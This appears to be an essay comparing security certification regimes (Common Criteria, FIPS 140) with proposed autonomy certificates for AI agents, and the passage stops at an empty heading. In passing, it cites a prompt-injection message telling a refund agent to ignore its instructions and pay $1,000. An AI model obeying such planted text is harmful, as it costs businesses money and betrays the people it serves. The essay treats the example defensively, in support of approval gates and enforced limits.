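# What security product certification teaches about certifying the autonomy of AI agents

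## What a certificate says, and what it would mean to certify an agent's autonomy

In third-party certification, a body independent of both seller and buyer examines a product, or has a laboratory examine it, and then states in writing that the product met a published set of requirements. Three regimes for software and hardware have run long enough to learn from. The Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products such as firewalls and smartcards. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption inside a declared boundary. IEC 62304 is an international standard for medical device software, and it sets how much development work a manufacturer must do and document according to the injury the software could cause.

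Researchers have recently proposed certificates for AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. A certificate would state how far an agent may act without a person's involvement. Whether experience certifying firewalls and pacemakers applies to agents depends on what certificates are for and what they grade.

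### Why buyers turn to a third party

Ross Anderson, who taught computer security at Cambridge, gave two reasons for certification in successive editions of his textbook *Security Engineering*. One is that buyers can't judge how secure a product is. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of that book, treats security as a "lemons market", in which bad products drive out good ones because customers can't measure quality and so won't pay extra for it. If customers go by brand name alone, Anderson remarks, the vendor may as well buy advertisements as hire security engineers. He thought the largest technology companies might have enough specialists to judge a professional product for themselves, but that banks did not. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes much the same argument about AI in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which presents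 independent assurance firms as a service to companies that lack the skill in house.

Anderson's other reason is that the party that pays for protection is often not the party that suffers when it fails. He gave this reason in *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), the same chapter in an earlier edition. The conflict is mild for burglar alarms, because the insurers who set the standards and run the test laboratories also bear much of the cost of burglaries, so they have reason to want a proper test. His harder case is a smartcard. The manufacturer wants a certificate from a government agency so that it can sell the card to a bank. The bank wants to use the certified card to shift liability for fraud to its customers, and the agency may be promoting some feature that nobody else wants. The cardholder has no say in any of this and will struggle to get redress from the bank, the manufacturer,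 the evaluator or the government. In Anderson's view, this can happen without anyone being a crook, as long as each manager follows the incentives of the job.

Both reasons apply to a simple AI agent. Suppose an online shop buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders and can refund customers' cards. The shop can watch a demonstration, but it probably can't read the vendor's code, and it can't try every message a fraudster might write. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives an example that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. Defending against such messages costs the vendor money, but if the defence fails, the shop loses the $1,000. Other failures would harm the shop's customers, for instance if the agent refuses a refund that the shop owes them. Those customers didn't choose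 the agent, and they are in roughly the same position as the cardholder in Anderson's example.

### From application to listing

A certification scheme has its own rules, laboratories and a body that issues the certificates. The vendor applies to have a product certified. An accredited laboratory, a private testing firm approved by the scheme, examines the product and writes a report; the vendor usually pays the laboratory. The issuing body reviews the report and decides whether to certify the product. The buyer then relies on the result, often because a rule requires it. The US National Security Agency, for example, keeps a list of commercial products that may be used in layered systems for protecting information. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, the agency adds a product only after the product has completed its Common Criteria evaluation and appears on the US scheme's own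 list of compliant products.

The certification of OpenSSL, a very widely used free library of encryption code, shows the sequence in practice. Its developers began the FIPS 140 validation of version 3.1.2 in 2022. A laboratory examines the module's design, documentation and implementation, and the encryption algorithms are tested separately. OpenSSL (2024) announced that the project had submitted its validation report on 29 December 2023 to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the US and Canadian body that reviews laboratory reports and issues the certificates. The module then appeared on a public list of modules in process. The developers had tested it on six combinations of operating system and processor, including Windows 10 on an Intel chip and macOS on an Apple one. They warned users that the CMVP would probably take months to assign a reviewer, and they declined to predict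 when the validation would end.

Certificate number 4985 came in March 2025, more than fourteen months after the submission and about three years after the start. OpenSSL (2025) told organisations in regulated fields, such as government agencies, hospitals and banks, that they could now deploy the module as validated and check its status on the official list. The certificate runs until 10 March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* explains that the CMVP then moves it to a list of historical certificates. By October 2025, OpenSSL and Lightship Security, an accredited laboratory, had jointly announced that they had submitted version 3.5.4 to the CMVP for validation.

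The finished certificate ties a named version of a named product to a standard and gives an end date. A buyer who reads it as "this software is secure" is assuming a good deal that it doesn't cover.

### Permission, evidence and harm

Most schemes also assign the product a level or class, and readers can easily misunderstand what it measures. At least three different grades would make sense for the refund agent.

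An autonomy level grades how far an agent is permitted to act without a person's involvement. The shop might let the agent refund up to $200 on its own and require a member of staff to approve anything larger. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the builder of a support agent describes a similar policy, with a hard limit per refund and an automatic pause and handover to a person after a run of errors. Permission can also vary from one action to the next. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests as a baseline that agents read data freely, make low-risk changes with one reviewer's approval, and face stricter approval for financial transactions. Under that policy, the refund agent would look up an order on its own but wait for a person's approval before paying, so it is awkward to describe the whole agent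 with a single level.

An assurance level indicates how thoroughly somebody checked a claim about a product. Suppose a vendor claims that its shop agent can't issue a refund above $200 without approval. A laboratory could read only the vendor's description of the limit, or it could inspect the code that enforces the limit and then spend two weeks trying to persuade the agent to exceed it. The longer examination justifies more confidence in the claim, but it doesn't make the agent safer unless the testers find a fault and the vendor repairs it. The claim can also be narrow. Strong evidence that the $200 limit holds doesn't show whether smaller refunds go to the right people. The Common Criteria deals with this by having the vendor write a security target, which states what the vendor claims the product does and under what assumptions. NATO's guidance advises buyers to decide what level of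 assurance they need, then read the security target and the certification report to see whether the product fits.

A harm class grades the worst injury or loss that a failure could cause. With a $200 limit and 1,000 refund requests a day, a flaw that let every false claim through could cost the shop up to $200,000 before anyone looked at the day's accounts. If a pharmacy used the same agent and let it cancel prescriptions, the worst case would be an injured patient. The harm class would rise even if the approval rules and the laboratory's evidence stayed the same.

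The three grades need not move together, and higher stakes do not always bring more evidence. Anderson reported in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the US Food and Drug Administration budgeted about half a day of engineering effort per medical device, all of it spent on paperwork because vendors did not supply the devices. He and his colleagues had two person-weeks when they helped to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

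How much an agent is permitted to do can also differ from how much harm it could cause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score nearly a million actions that agents had performed through its models, rating each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were simulations. The autonomy score also reflects how independently the agent appeared to be working, which is not quite the same as what its owner had permitted. Still, noise in the scoring is unlikely to explain gaps that wide.

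The three historical regimes each grade something different. The Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria grade evidence. The software safety classes of IEC 62304, which run from A to C, grade harm. The levels of FIPS 140 grade the protection built into the module, such as its resistance to physical tampering. None of the three grades permission. The "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, also grade evidence, so they are not autonomy levels either. An agent with a high autonomy level and a low assurance level would be allowed to do a great deal after very little checking.

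### Autonomy as a design choice

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent and notes that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's study of autonomy defined an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The simpler definition works better for certification because it treats a system that must ask before every step as an agent with very little autonomy. Such a system would hardly qualify as an agent if the definition required independence.

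Autonomy has competing definitions too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and distinguishes it from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which they can set separately from the agent's capability. A certificate that states a permission needs the second definition, since an owner can grant or withdraw a permission without changing what the agent can do.

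A developer can make this choice with a single setting. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of instructions for developers, gives the example of a support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. The model can still request a cancellation, but the program pauses and records the request as pending instead of running the tool. After a person approves or rejects the request, the run resumes from where it stopped. Without the setting, the same model, with the same skill and tools, cancels orders on its own.

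A very skilled agent can therefore have almost no autonomy, because its owner makes it ask before every step, while a careless shop could let a bad agent run unsupervised all night. The approval setting doesn't test whether the refund agent is good at spotting fraud. Feng and colleagues give a more reasonable example, in which an agent of modest ability works alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. Taking away the refund agent's access to payments would limit what it can do at all, whereas an approval step limits what it can do alone.

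Usage data also support this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Differences in skill between models can't easily explain a gap between users of the same product. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong, so counting approval prompts alone would understate how closely they were supervising the agent.

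The agent's skill still matters to the decision. OpenAI sensibly advises sending large refunds and other high-stakes actions to a person until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, which treats autonomy as something an owner extends in response to evidence. A permission also needs enforcement. In its instructions, OpenAI warns that some automatic checks run only on the first agent in a chain, and it tells developers to put the check next to the tool that could cause harm. A shop that only wrote "always ask before refunding more than $200" into the agent's instructions would be relying on the model to obey.

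Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate in which a third party would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. They define five levels by the role left to the user. The developer would have to show that the agent behaves at the level claimed and no higher. The shop could not conclude from the certificate that the agent handles refunds well, or learn from the level alone how hard anyone had tested the claim or how much money a failure could cost.

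### Four questions for every regime

The three older regimes differ in almost every respect, including who runs them and the risks they are meant to reduce. Four questions let us compare them with one another and with any scheme for agents.

- What do the levels mean? A shop that sees a number on a certificate has to know whether it stands for permission, evidence, harm or something else, and whether other buyers read it the same way.
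- Who pays for the evaluation, and how much? The price decides which vendors can afford to apply. The choice of payer affects how free the laboratory is to deliver bad news.
- What happens when the product changes? The refund agent's vendor may replace the underlying model, or the shop may connect a new tool. A scheme then needs rules for re-evaluation, the checking it requires before a changed product may keep or regain its certificate.
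- How do people game the scheme? A vendor might look for a lenient laboratory, or word the claim so that it leaves out the part of the product most likely to fail.

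## 1983 to 2008: from the Orange Book to the seven levels of the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging how secure a computer system was, which became known as the Orange Book. The department believed it paid too much for secure computers because hardly anyone else bought them. If it could persuade makers of ordinary operating systems to build in strong protection as standard, the market would grow and prices would fall.

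### The Orange Book and ITSEC

The Orange Book sorted systems into classes, which Anderson describes in *System Evaluation and Assurance*. He starts from C1, which people treated as no protection. At C2, individual users could decide who read their files, and the system kept an audit record. Windows NT reached C2, but only on workstations without disks. At B1, the system put a label such as Secret on every file and enforced the rules about who could read it, whatever the users wanted. B2 added penetration testing, a formal model of the security policy and a search for covert channels, hidden routes through which information can leak. B3 required a minimal, tamper-resistant core that checked every request for access. A1 required the same protection as B3, plus a proof that the specification of that core matched the policy.

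Up to B3, a higher class meant both more protection and more checking. The class also determined which levels of material a system could hold together. A B3 system could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret material, or Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, but not all four. In that respect the Orange Book was closer to an autonomy certificate than the Common Criteria were, because the evaluation led to a rule about what an owner could let the machine do.

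Government staff evaluated products at public expense. An agency that wanted a product asked the NSA to assign people to it, and the work could take two or three years. The evaluators worked for the side that would rely on the result, so they had little reason to go easy on the vendor. But by the time a product passed, it was usually one or two generations behind what was on sale. Commercial buyers didn't want it, and the defence market stayed small and expensive.

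France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published their own criteria, called ITSEC, in 1990. In Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, a former evaluator explains that ITSEC separated security features from assurance. In theory, a vendor could build a very simple product and have it checked very thoroughly, which the Orange Book had not allowed.

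ITSEC also moved all but the highest-level evaluations to commercial laboratories paid by the vendor. Governments hoped this would save public money and encourage competition. Anderson calls the arrangement "a pernicious innovation", because it gave vendors a reason to look for the easiest laboratory. He contrasts it with the independent checking NASA commissioned for manned space flight, where a competitor of the system's builder did the checking and was paid according to how many bugs it found.

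### One standard, accepted abroad

By the early 1990s a vendor selling to several governments needed separate evaluations in the United States, Canada and Europe, and defence budgets were shrinking. The governments agreed to replace their national criteria with one standard, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work in 1994 and 1995. They chose the European model, in which features were kept separate from assurance, commercial laboratories did most of the evaluating, and vendors paid. The US scheme came under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and the government's standards institute, NIST, set up in 1997.

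In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the UK signed an arrangement to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4, the fourth of the seven assurance levels. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 22 member countries by February 2006, nine that issued certificates and 13 that only accepted them. A vendor could sell in all 22 after one evaluation, although any country could still refuse a certificate on grounds of national security. The arrangement also meant that members accepted certificates from the least demanding of the nine schemes on the same terms as those from the strictest.

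### What the vendor writes and what the laboratory does

A company that wants a certificate for a firewall first defines the target of evaluation, which is the only product configuration the certificate will cover. This might be version 4.1 of the software on one model of hardware with remote administration switched off.

The company then writes its security target, which lists the threats the firewall should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings (for example, that only trained administrators can reach it), the security functions the company claims for it and the EAL the company wants. The Common Criteria supply catalogues of standard wording for all this. For instance, the code FAU marks requirements about audit records, and ADO_DEL.2 requires the developer to document delivery procedures so that a customer can detect an altered copy. Tables then link each threat to the objectives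 that address it, and each objective to the threats or assumptions that make it necessary.

Buyers can also write requirements in advance for a whole type of product, such as firewalls. These requirements are called a protection profile, and a company that claims to meet one adapts it to its own product in the security target. The US scheme always required a security target but not a profile. Anyone, not just buyers, could write a profile and pay a laboratory to evaluate it.

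The laboratory then analyses the documents and tests the firewall against the security target. Government and contractor validators review this work for NIAP as it proceeds. When NIAP issues the certificate, it also publishes a validation report summarising the results. The laboratory's own report stays confidential, as a diagram in the GAO report shows, so a buyer can read the claims and the verdict but not the full evidence.

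### What each level adds

GAO summarises the seven levels in an appendix, and *Common Criteria Evaluations*, Young's computer science lecture at the University of Texas, lists how formal each design document has to be. A formal document is written in mathematics so that people can prove things about it, while a semiformal one uses a restricted notation with defined meanings. The last column below gives the number of products at each level in a US list of 186 products, which Route Fifty's *Under attack* published in August 2007.

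| Level | Official name | What it adds | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against a specification and reads the user guidance | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor hands over design information and its own test results | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The laboratory confirms a selection of the vendor's tests, and the vendor shows that it looked for obvious weaknesses | 33 |
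| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The laboratory studies the detailed design and a sample of the code, and searches for weaknesses itself | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The vendor supplies a formal model of the security policy and a semiformal design; the product must resist moderately capable attackers | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The detailed design is semiformal too; the product must resist highly capable attackers | 0 |
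| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The functional specification and high-level design are formal, and the laboratory confirms all of the vendor's test results | 2 |

For the firewall, EAL1 would involve little more than trying out the advertised functions using the manual. At EAL4 the laboratory would also examine how the designers had divided the software into parts, and whether the design did what the security target claimed. At EAL7 the company would need a mathematical specification of the firewall, and Young warns students that nobody can work backwards to one from finished code. He lists the implementation as informal even at EAL7, so the mathematics covers the design but not the code that customers run.

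About 95% of the products on the 2007 list were at EAL2, EAL3 or EAL4. The recognition arrangement did not apply above EAL4, and in the United States only the NSA tested products at those higher levels. Vendors had thus largely avoided them before governments retreated from them too.

The level also depended on requirements that varied widely in quality. Anderson compared three profiles that would have looked equal to a buyer who checked only the level, since all were set at EAL4 with some additions. One, for German health workers' cards, covered physical tampering and other attacks in detail and tied each protection to its purpose. The smartcard industry's own profile dealt mostly with keeping the chip's design secret, through measures such as shredding documents, although most real attacks didn't need the design. Researchers later found flaws in certified chips. A profile for cash machines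 included clip art and stated that it had "elected not to include any security policy".

### Prices, delays and a guaranteed market

Jean Schaffer, then director of NIAP, gave the laboratories' cost figures at a conference in October 2004, according to a trade-press account that the security blogger Shostack (2004) quotes in *Common Criteria*. An EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

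Vendors' experience was often worse than these figures suggest, partly because laboratories and vendors measured different periods. Laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. GAO found that vendors counted from the decision to seek a certificate until it arrived, and the paperwork alone took about six months on average before testing could begin. Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company, cited studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000. According to *The Common Criteria*, Jackson's 2007 column about Smith's research, aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could also double a product's development time. Vendors paid for their own labour as well as the laboratory's fee. Oracle claimed in advertisements that each of its fourteen evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment, though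 it had an incentive to exaggerate.

Companies paid for evaluation largely because of a procurement rule. Under a US policy of January 2000, agencies buying commercial security products for "national security systems" had to choose products validated under the Common Criteria or FIPS 140 from 1 July 2002. National security systems are government systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence and certain military purposes. The US list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. But the rule exempted earlier purchases and let agencies defer compliance case by case, and Smith thought agencies found it reasonably easy to evade. He also estimated that 49% of participating vendors had dropped out of evaluation since 2002, after allowing for mergers and bankruptcies.

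Growth put pressure on the government too. In fiscal year 2005, NIAP lost about ten validators while five to seven new products were entering evaluation each month. Training a replacement took one to two years.

Products also changed faster than the scheme could evaluate them. A vendor with a new version could pay for a full re-evaluation or join a maintenance programme under which NIAP validated only the changes. Even so, when GAO surveyed the 18 large agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the versions on the list were out of date. Outdated versions were also a security problem. Anderson recalls that the first real distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many hijacked machines flood a victim with traffic, used hospital PCs. The approval process of the time had forced the hospitals to keep running an obsolete and unsafe configuration.

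### The Windows 2000 certificate

On 25 October 2002 Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, and Microsoft publicised it heavily. According to *Windows and Common Criteria*, Redmond Channel Partner's guide for administrators, the evaluators examined three editions of the system with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, on named models of Compaq and Dell computers. They evaluated functions such as logging in, file permissions, audit records and the directory that manages users across a network, but not e-mail services, web applications, the firewall functions or remote terminal sessions. An administrator who departed from the specified set-up could no longer say that the machine met the evaluated standard.

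The Windows 2000 evaluation included network adapters and floppy drives and could apply to a whole network of Windows 2000 machines. Anderson's description of Windows and Linux evaluations as typically covering a workstation with no network connection or removable media is therefore too harsh in this case. The evaluation was limited more seriously by its assumptions about who would use the network.

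Microsoft had chosen the NSA's Controlled Access Protection Profile, whose requirements came from class C2 of the 1985 edition of the Orange Book. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and offered protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* lists further assumptions, including competent administrators, a building that keeps intruders away from the machines, and a network on which every other system is under the same management. A server open to the internet doesn't meet the last assumption. A comparable certificate for the refund agent would rest on careful tests in which every customer was honest.

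The best-known criticism of the certificate came from Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival operating system. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he advised anyone relying on the profile not to connect the machine to the internet, run e-mail or install software from anyone they couldn't trust completely. He conceded that the profile was the most complete standard one for operating systems and that commercial Unix-based systems did no better. But he argued that a high assurance level couldn't make up for weak requirements. If a buyer needs software that paints the screen black, EAL4 confidence in a program that paints it red doesn't help.

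Shapiro also attacked EAL4 itself. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is all there but never checks the numbers, and he wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. Jarvis (2004) corrected him in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, quoting the official evaluation manual, which requires EAL4 evaluators to examine a subset of the code, test some of the security functions independently and do their own vulnerability analysis. Shapiro (2002) had himself been more generous in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post in which he wrote that EAL3 required little more than a working quality-assurance process, whereas "to achieve EAL4 you actually need to have a design".

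Jarvis made the stronger argument about the rules, but it is less clear how much they should reassure a buyer. The manual let the evaluator decide how much code to sample, and Jarvis himself cites an estimate of 60 million lines for Windows 2000. The vulnerability analysis had to show resistance only to attackers with "low attack potential".

The two men agreed that the profile was weak. Jarvis argued in its defence that nobody should have expected more from an EAL, because it describes how much checking took place, while the security target describes what the evaluators checked. NIAP also warned buyers that an EAL alone couldn't show how robust a product's security was. This is a correct reading of the standard, but vendors had little reason to repeat the warning. When six more Windows products received EAL4 certificates, Microsoft (2005) described the Common Criteria as a standard for "ensuring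 that IT products conform to stringent security requirements". A reader of TaoSecurity's blog quoted a firewall company that called its EAL4+ rating "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings", although the plus sign means only that the product met some extra assurance requirement.

The Windows case also shows that the evaluation level can rise while the profile's assumption of cooperative users stays the same. The NSA had written the profile for EAL3, and in another message to the same list Shapiro wondered how anyone could properly have issued an EAL4 result against it. He suspected that Microsoft's additions to the profile explained the result, and the Redmond Channel Partner guide confirms that the security target contained additions and upgrades meant to reach EAL4.

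### Did the testing improve products?

Schaffer defended the programme by saying that critics who complained about the cost had no first-hand knowledge of the testing. According to *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*, a report of the same 2004 talk, she said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and had led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40%. These are real benefits if the figures are right. Shostack thought them poor value and offered to run a compiler's warnings over the code and award his own seal of approval for half the price. If the 30% rate held at EAL2, laboratory fees would come to $330,000 to $570,000 for each product from which testing removed an exploitable flaw.

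The figures were rough. The Defense Department told GAO that most of its statistics for 2004 and 2005 came from informal queries to the laboratories and were meant for presentations. Confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors had discouraged more systematic data collection. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and all four vendors GAO asked said that evaluators had found flaws in their products or documentation. GAO also learned that a vendor could respond to a flaw by withdrawing the faulty feature from the evaluation. The vendor then received its certificate and could leave the feature in the product without fixing it.

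Fifteen of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits. Eleven said the list helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the documentation. GAO did not report fewer security incidents among the benefits. It concluded that nobody had measured whether the process worked, and the Defense Department agreed to start collecting better data.

By August 2006 the scheme had issued 154 certificates, according to *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update* (Dale, 2006). Audrey Dale, who directed the scheme after Schaffer, told Route Fifty a year later that "defending the program is a full-time effort". She said that government needed security, vendors needed to make money, and NIAP was trying to find a compromise. She called the length of evaluations a huge problem and said that checking only the changes between releases had brought some progress.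 She rejected the industry's request to start evaluations earlier because NIAP wanted to evaluate finished products.

Her critics in the same article included Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He said that evaluators tested the paperwork and not the product, which was an exaggeration for the reasons Jarvis had given. His point about price is harder to dismiss. He would have accepted an evaluation that took a few weeks and cost $10,000, but he thought that vendors should spend millions on improving the product itself. Smith believed that evaluations did produce more secure products and doubted only that they were the best use of the money.

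### Choosing an easy laboratory

Schaffer also reported in 2004 that every product evaluated so far had passed. An innocent explanation, which Shostack gives, is that a vendor whose product falls short can fix it and try again in private, so the public never sees a failure. Anderson argued, less innocently, that because vendors choose and pay the laboratory, they will look for the one that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest, and a laboratory with a reputation for strictness will lose customers.

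The former evaluator writing for Microsoft uses an imaginary operating system to explain how vendors reason. Its maker would first look for the country with the easiest process. It would then hire the cheapest evaluation team on a fixed-price contract, which gives the team a reason not to raise new demands. Finally, it would submit as few components as possible, leaving out graphics and complicated network functions, because even a small evaluated core earns a certificate it can advertise. He adds that when he was new to evaluation, all his vendors eventually asked for "the minimum changes" that would get them through.

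By 2007 Shapiro was saying that vendors did go to a second evaluator when the first wouldn't give them what they wanted. Anderson's example is the electronic tachograph, which records how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. The French wrote a relaxed protection profile for it and sent it to a British laboratory that knew about military software but nothing about smartcards. The laboratory took the job and approved the profile. The British government had opposed the profile, but could not challenge the result without undermining confidence in the Common Criteria.

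Governments had foreseen the problem and could withdraw a laboratory's licence. Anderson doubted the threat because he saw no usable way for an outsider with solid evidence of incompetence to get a laboratory struck off. All of this is testimony from people with long experience and, in some cases, a grievance. The evidence lacks a comparison of how several laboratories examine the same product, and outsiders could hardly make one from confidential reports. Still, the incentive is clear enough, and the account of the vendors' side comes from someone who had dealt with vendors directly.

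### "Evaluated" but not certified

In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson published a study of two card payment terminals used in British shops, made by Ingenico and Verifone. Tampering with either was supposed to cost an attacker $25,000. IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* reported that the researchers needed a bent paperclip, a needle and a short length of wire. They could then tap the line between the card and the terminal, which carried the customer's PIN unencrypted, and get enough data to make a working magnetic-stripe copy of the card. The PIN was unencrypted because British banks had chosen a cheaper type of card, which the researchers estimated had saved perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million accounts.

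Visa had approved both terminals. The Ingenico device had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked how it had passed, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw the British scheme, replied that the device had been "evaluated" but never "certified". A licensed laboratory had written a report for APACS, but no government body had reviewed it. APACS wouldn't name the laboratory or release the report. GCHQ objected to false claims of certification but not to the word "evaluated", although the official website listed its certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products".

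Anderson writes in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that Visa refused to withdraw its approval and that the British government said the matter wasn't its problem. He saw a systemic failure, partly because the protection profile required something that no terminal of that kind could provide. The case is weaker evidence about official certification, because no certification body had checked the work. But it shows that a licensed laboratory could pass a weak product when nobody reviewed its work, and that a shopkeeper had almost no chance of telling the two labels apart.

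The three researchers proposed a reward for anyone who found a vulnerability in an evaluated product that the public had to rely on, set at $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification body that had licensed the laboratory would pay the reward, which would give it a financial reason to discipline careless evaluators.

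## 1994 to 2026: FIPS 140 and the certificate that covers one version

FIPS 140 applies to a smaller object than the Common Criteria do, and it gives the vendor less say in what the laboratory tests. The US government issued FIPS 140-1 in 1994, replaced it with FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and approved the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. The suffix is the edition number, which is easy to confuse with the standard's four security levels. SafeLogic, which sells validated modules, explains the difference to its customers.

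US federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the official overview of the scheme. This rule creates the demand for certificates, because an agency that has to encrypt data needs a validated module, however good the unvalidated alternatives are. The CMVP has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began.

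A certificate doesn't give a vendor the right to sell to the government. The CMVP supplies evidence about a module, and other parts of government decide who may sell it. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from doing business with certain companies, but the CMVP continued to validate modules from any company, according to NIST's *Archived Notices*. In November 2026, NIST's list of validations in process included a module from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker named in the law.

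### The boundary and the four levels

The vendor starts by drawing a boundary around the parts that encrypt data and hold keys. The boundary might enclose a single chip in an encrypted disk or one software library in a web server. The laboratory examines only what is inside. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) points out that nobody checks the application that calls the module, the access controls around it or the people who hold its administrator cards.

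Vendors have good engineering reasons to draw the boundary tightly, since a small module is easier to test and needs changing less often. Jason Lawlor works for Lightship Security, the laboratory that submitted a module jointly with OpenSSL. In his conference talk, *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), he advised developers to choose the "smallest usable boundary" and told them that a larger scope earns "no brownie points". This advice also resembles the tactic of Common Criteria vendors who submitted as few components as they could.

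The four levels mainly add physical protection.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, self-tests and ordinary production-quality components; software alone can qualify |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show when somebody has tampered with the device, and a check that the operator is entitled to a role such as administrator |
| 3 | Stronger barriers and a response to tampering, such as erasing the keys when someone opens the case; operators must identify themselves individually |
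| 4 | A protective envelope that detects attempts to break in from any side, and defences against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

A higher level doesn't mean stronger encryption. AES, the US government's standard encryption method, has to produce the same output in a Level 1 library as in a Level 4 device. The level matters most when an attacker may get hold of the hardware. A Level 1 library may be sensible on a server in a guarded building. On a lost laptop, the same library gives no protection against someone who can open the machine and read its memory.

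Most software stays at Level 1 because it has no case to seal. The public record of the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Google's Go language, lists an overall level of 1 and marks physical security as not applicable. Laboratories rate a module separately in several areas, and the overall level can't exceed the lowest of those ratings. The key store in Apple's chips, for instance, is rated Level 3 for physical security but Level 2 overall.

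### Tests with known answers

The algorithm tests are the clearest part of the scheme. A hash function, for example, turns a message of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Every correct implementation of SHA-256 turns the message "abc" into a fingerprint that begins ba7816bf. The tester gives the module many inputs and compares each output with the correct one. One wrong digit is a failure, and two laboratories testing the same module should get the same result.

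Geomys, the company that maintains the Go module, reported in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that the algorithm certificate for version 1.26.0 ran to 3,366 rows, because it covered many algorithms on many combinations of operating system and processor. A validated module must also repeat a few known-answer tests when it runs, so that it stops if its code has become corrupted.

Few claims in a Common Criteria security target can be checked so simply. Microsoft could choose a profile that assumed friendly users, but a FIPS vendor can't change AES to suit its product. Lawlor tells vendors that "100% conformance is required". Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* explains that the US Common Criteria scheme won't certify a product until its cryptography has at least an algorithm certificate from NIST, where NIST has a test for it.

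Much of a validation still depends on judgement. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three kinds: reviews of the vendor's documents, inspection of the source code and tests that run the module. Only the tests that run the module can be checked against a known answer, and some of those can't. Some requirements have no separate test, and the vendor simply declares that the module meets them.

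Randomness is especially hard to test. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so no tester can look up the correct output of a good source of randomness. The laboratory has to argue from samples and from a description of how the source works. In February 2026 the randomness evidence was delaying the Go module. Its developers had finished the algorithm and functional tests, but reviewers of that evidence wanted data that the laboratory had apparently never requested. Geomys complained that the relevant procedures didn't seem to be public.

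Of the 174 modules on NIST's list of modules in process on 23 November 2026, 72 were in comment resolution, the stage in which the CMVP and the laboratory work through the CMVP's queries about the laboratory's report. Common Criteria evaluators at least try to assess a whole product. FIPS 140 gives clearer verdicts, though only for part of the work, because it addresses a narrower question.

### What the vendor pays

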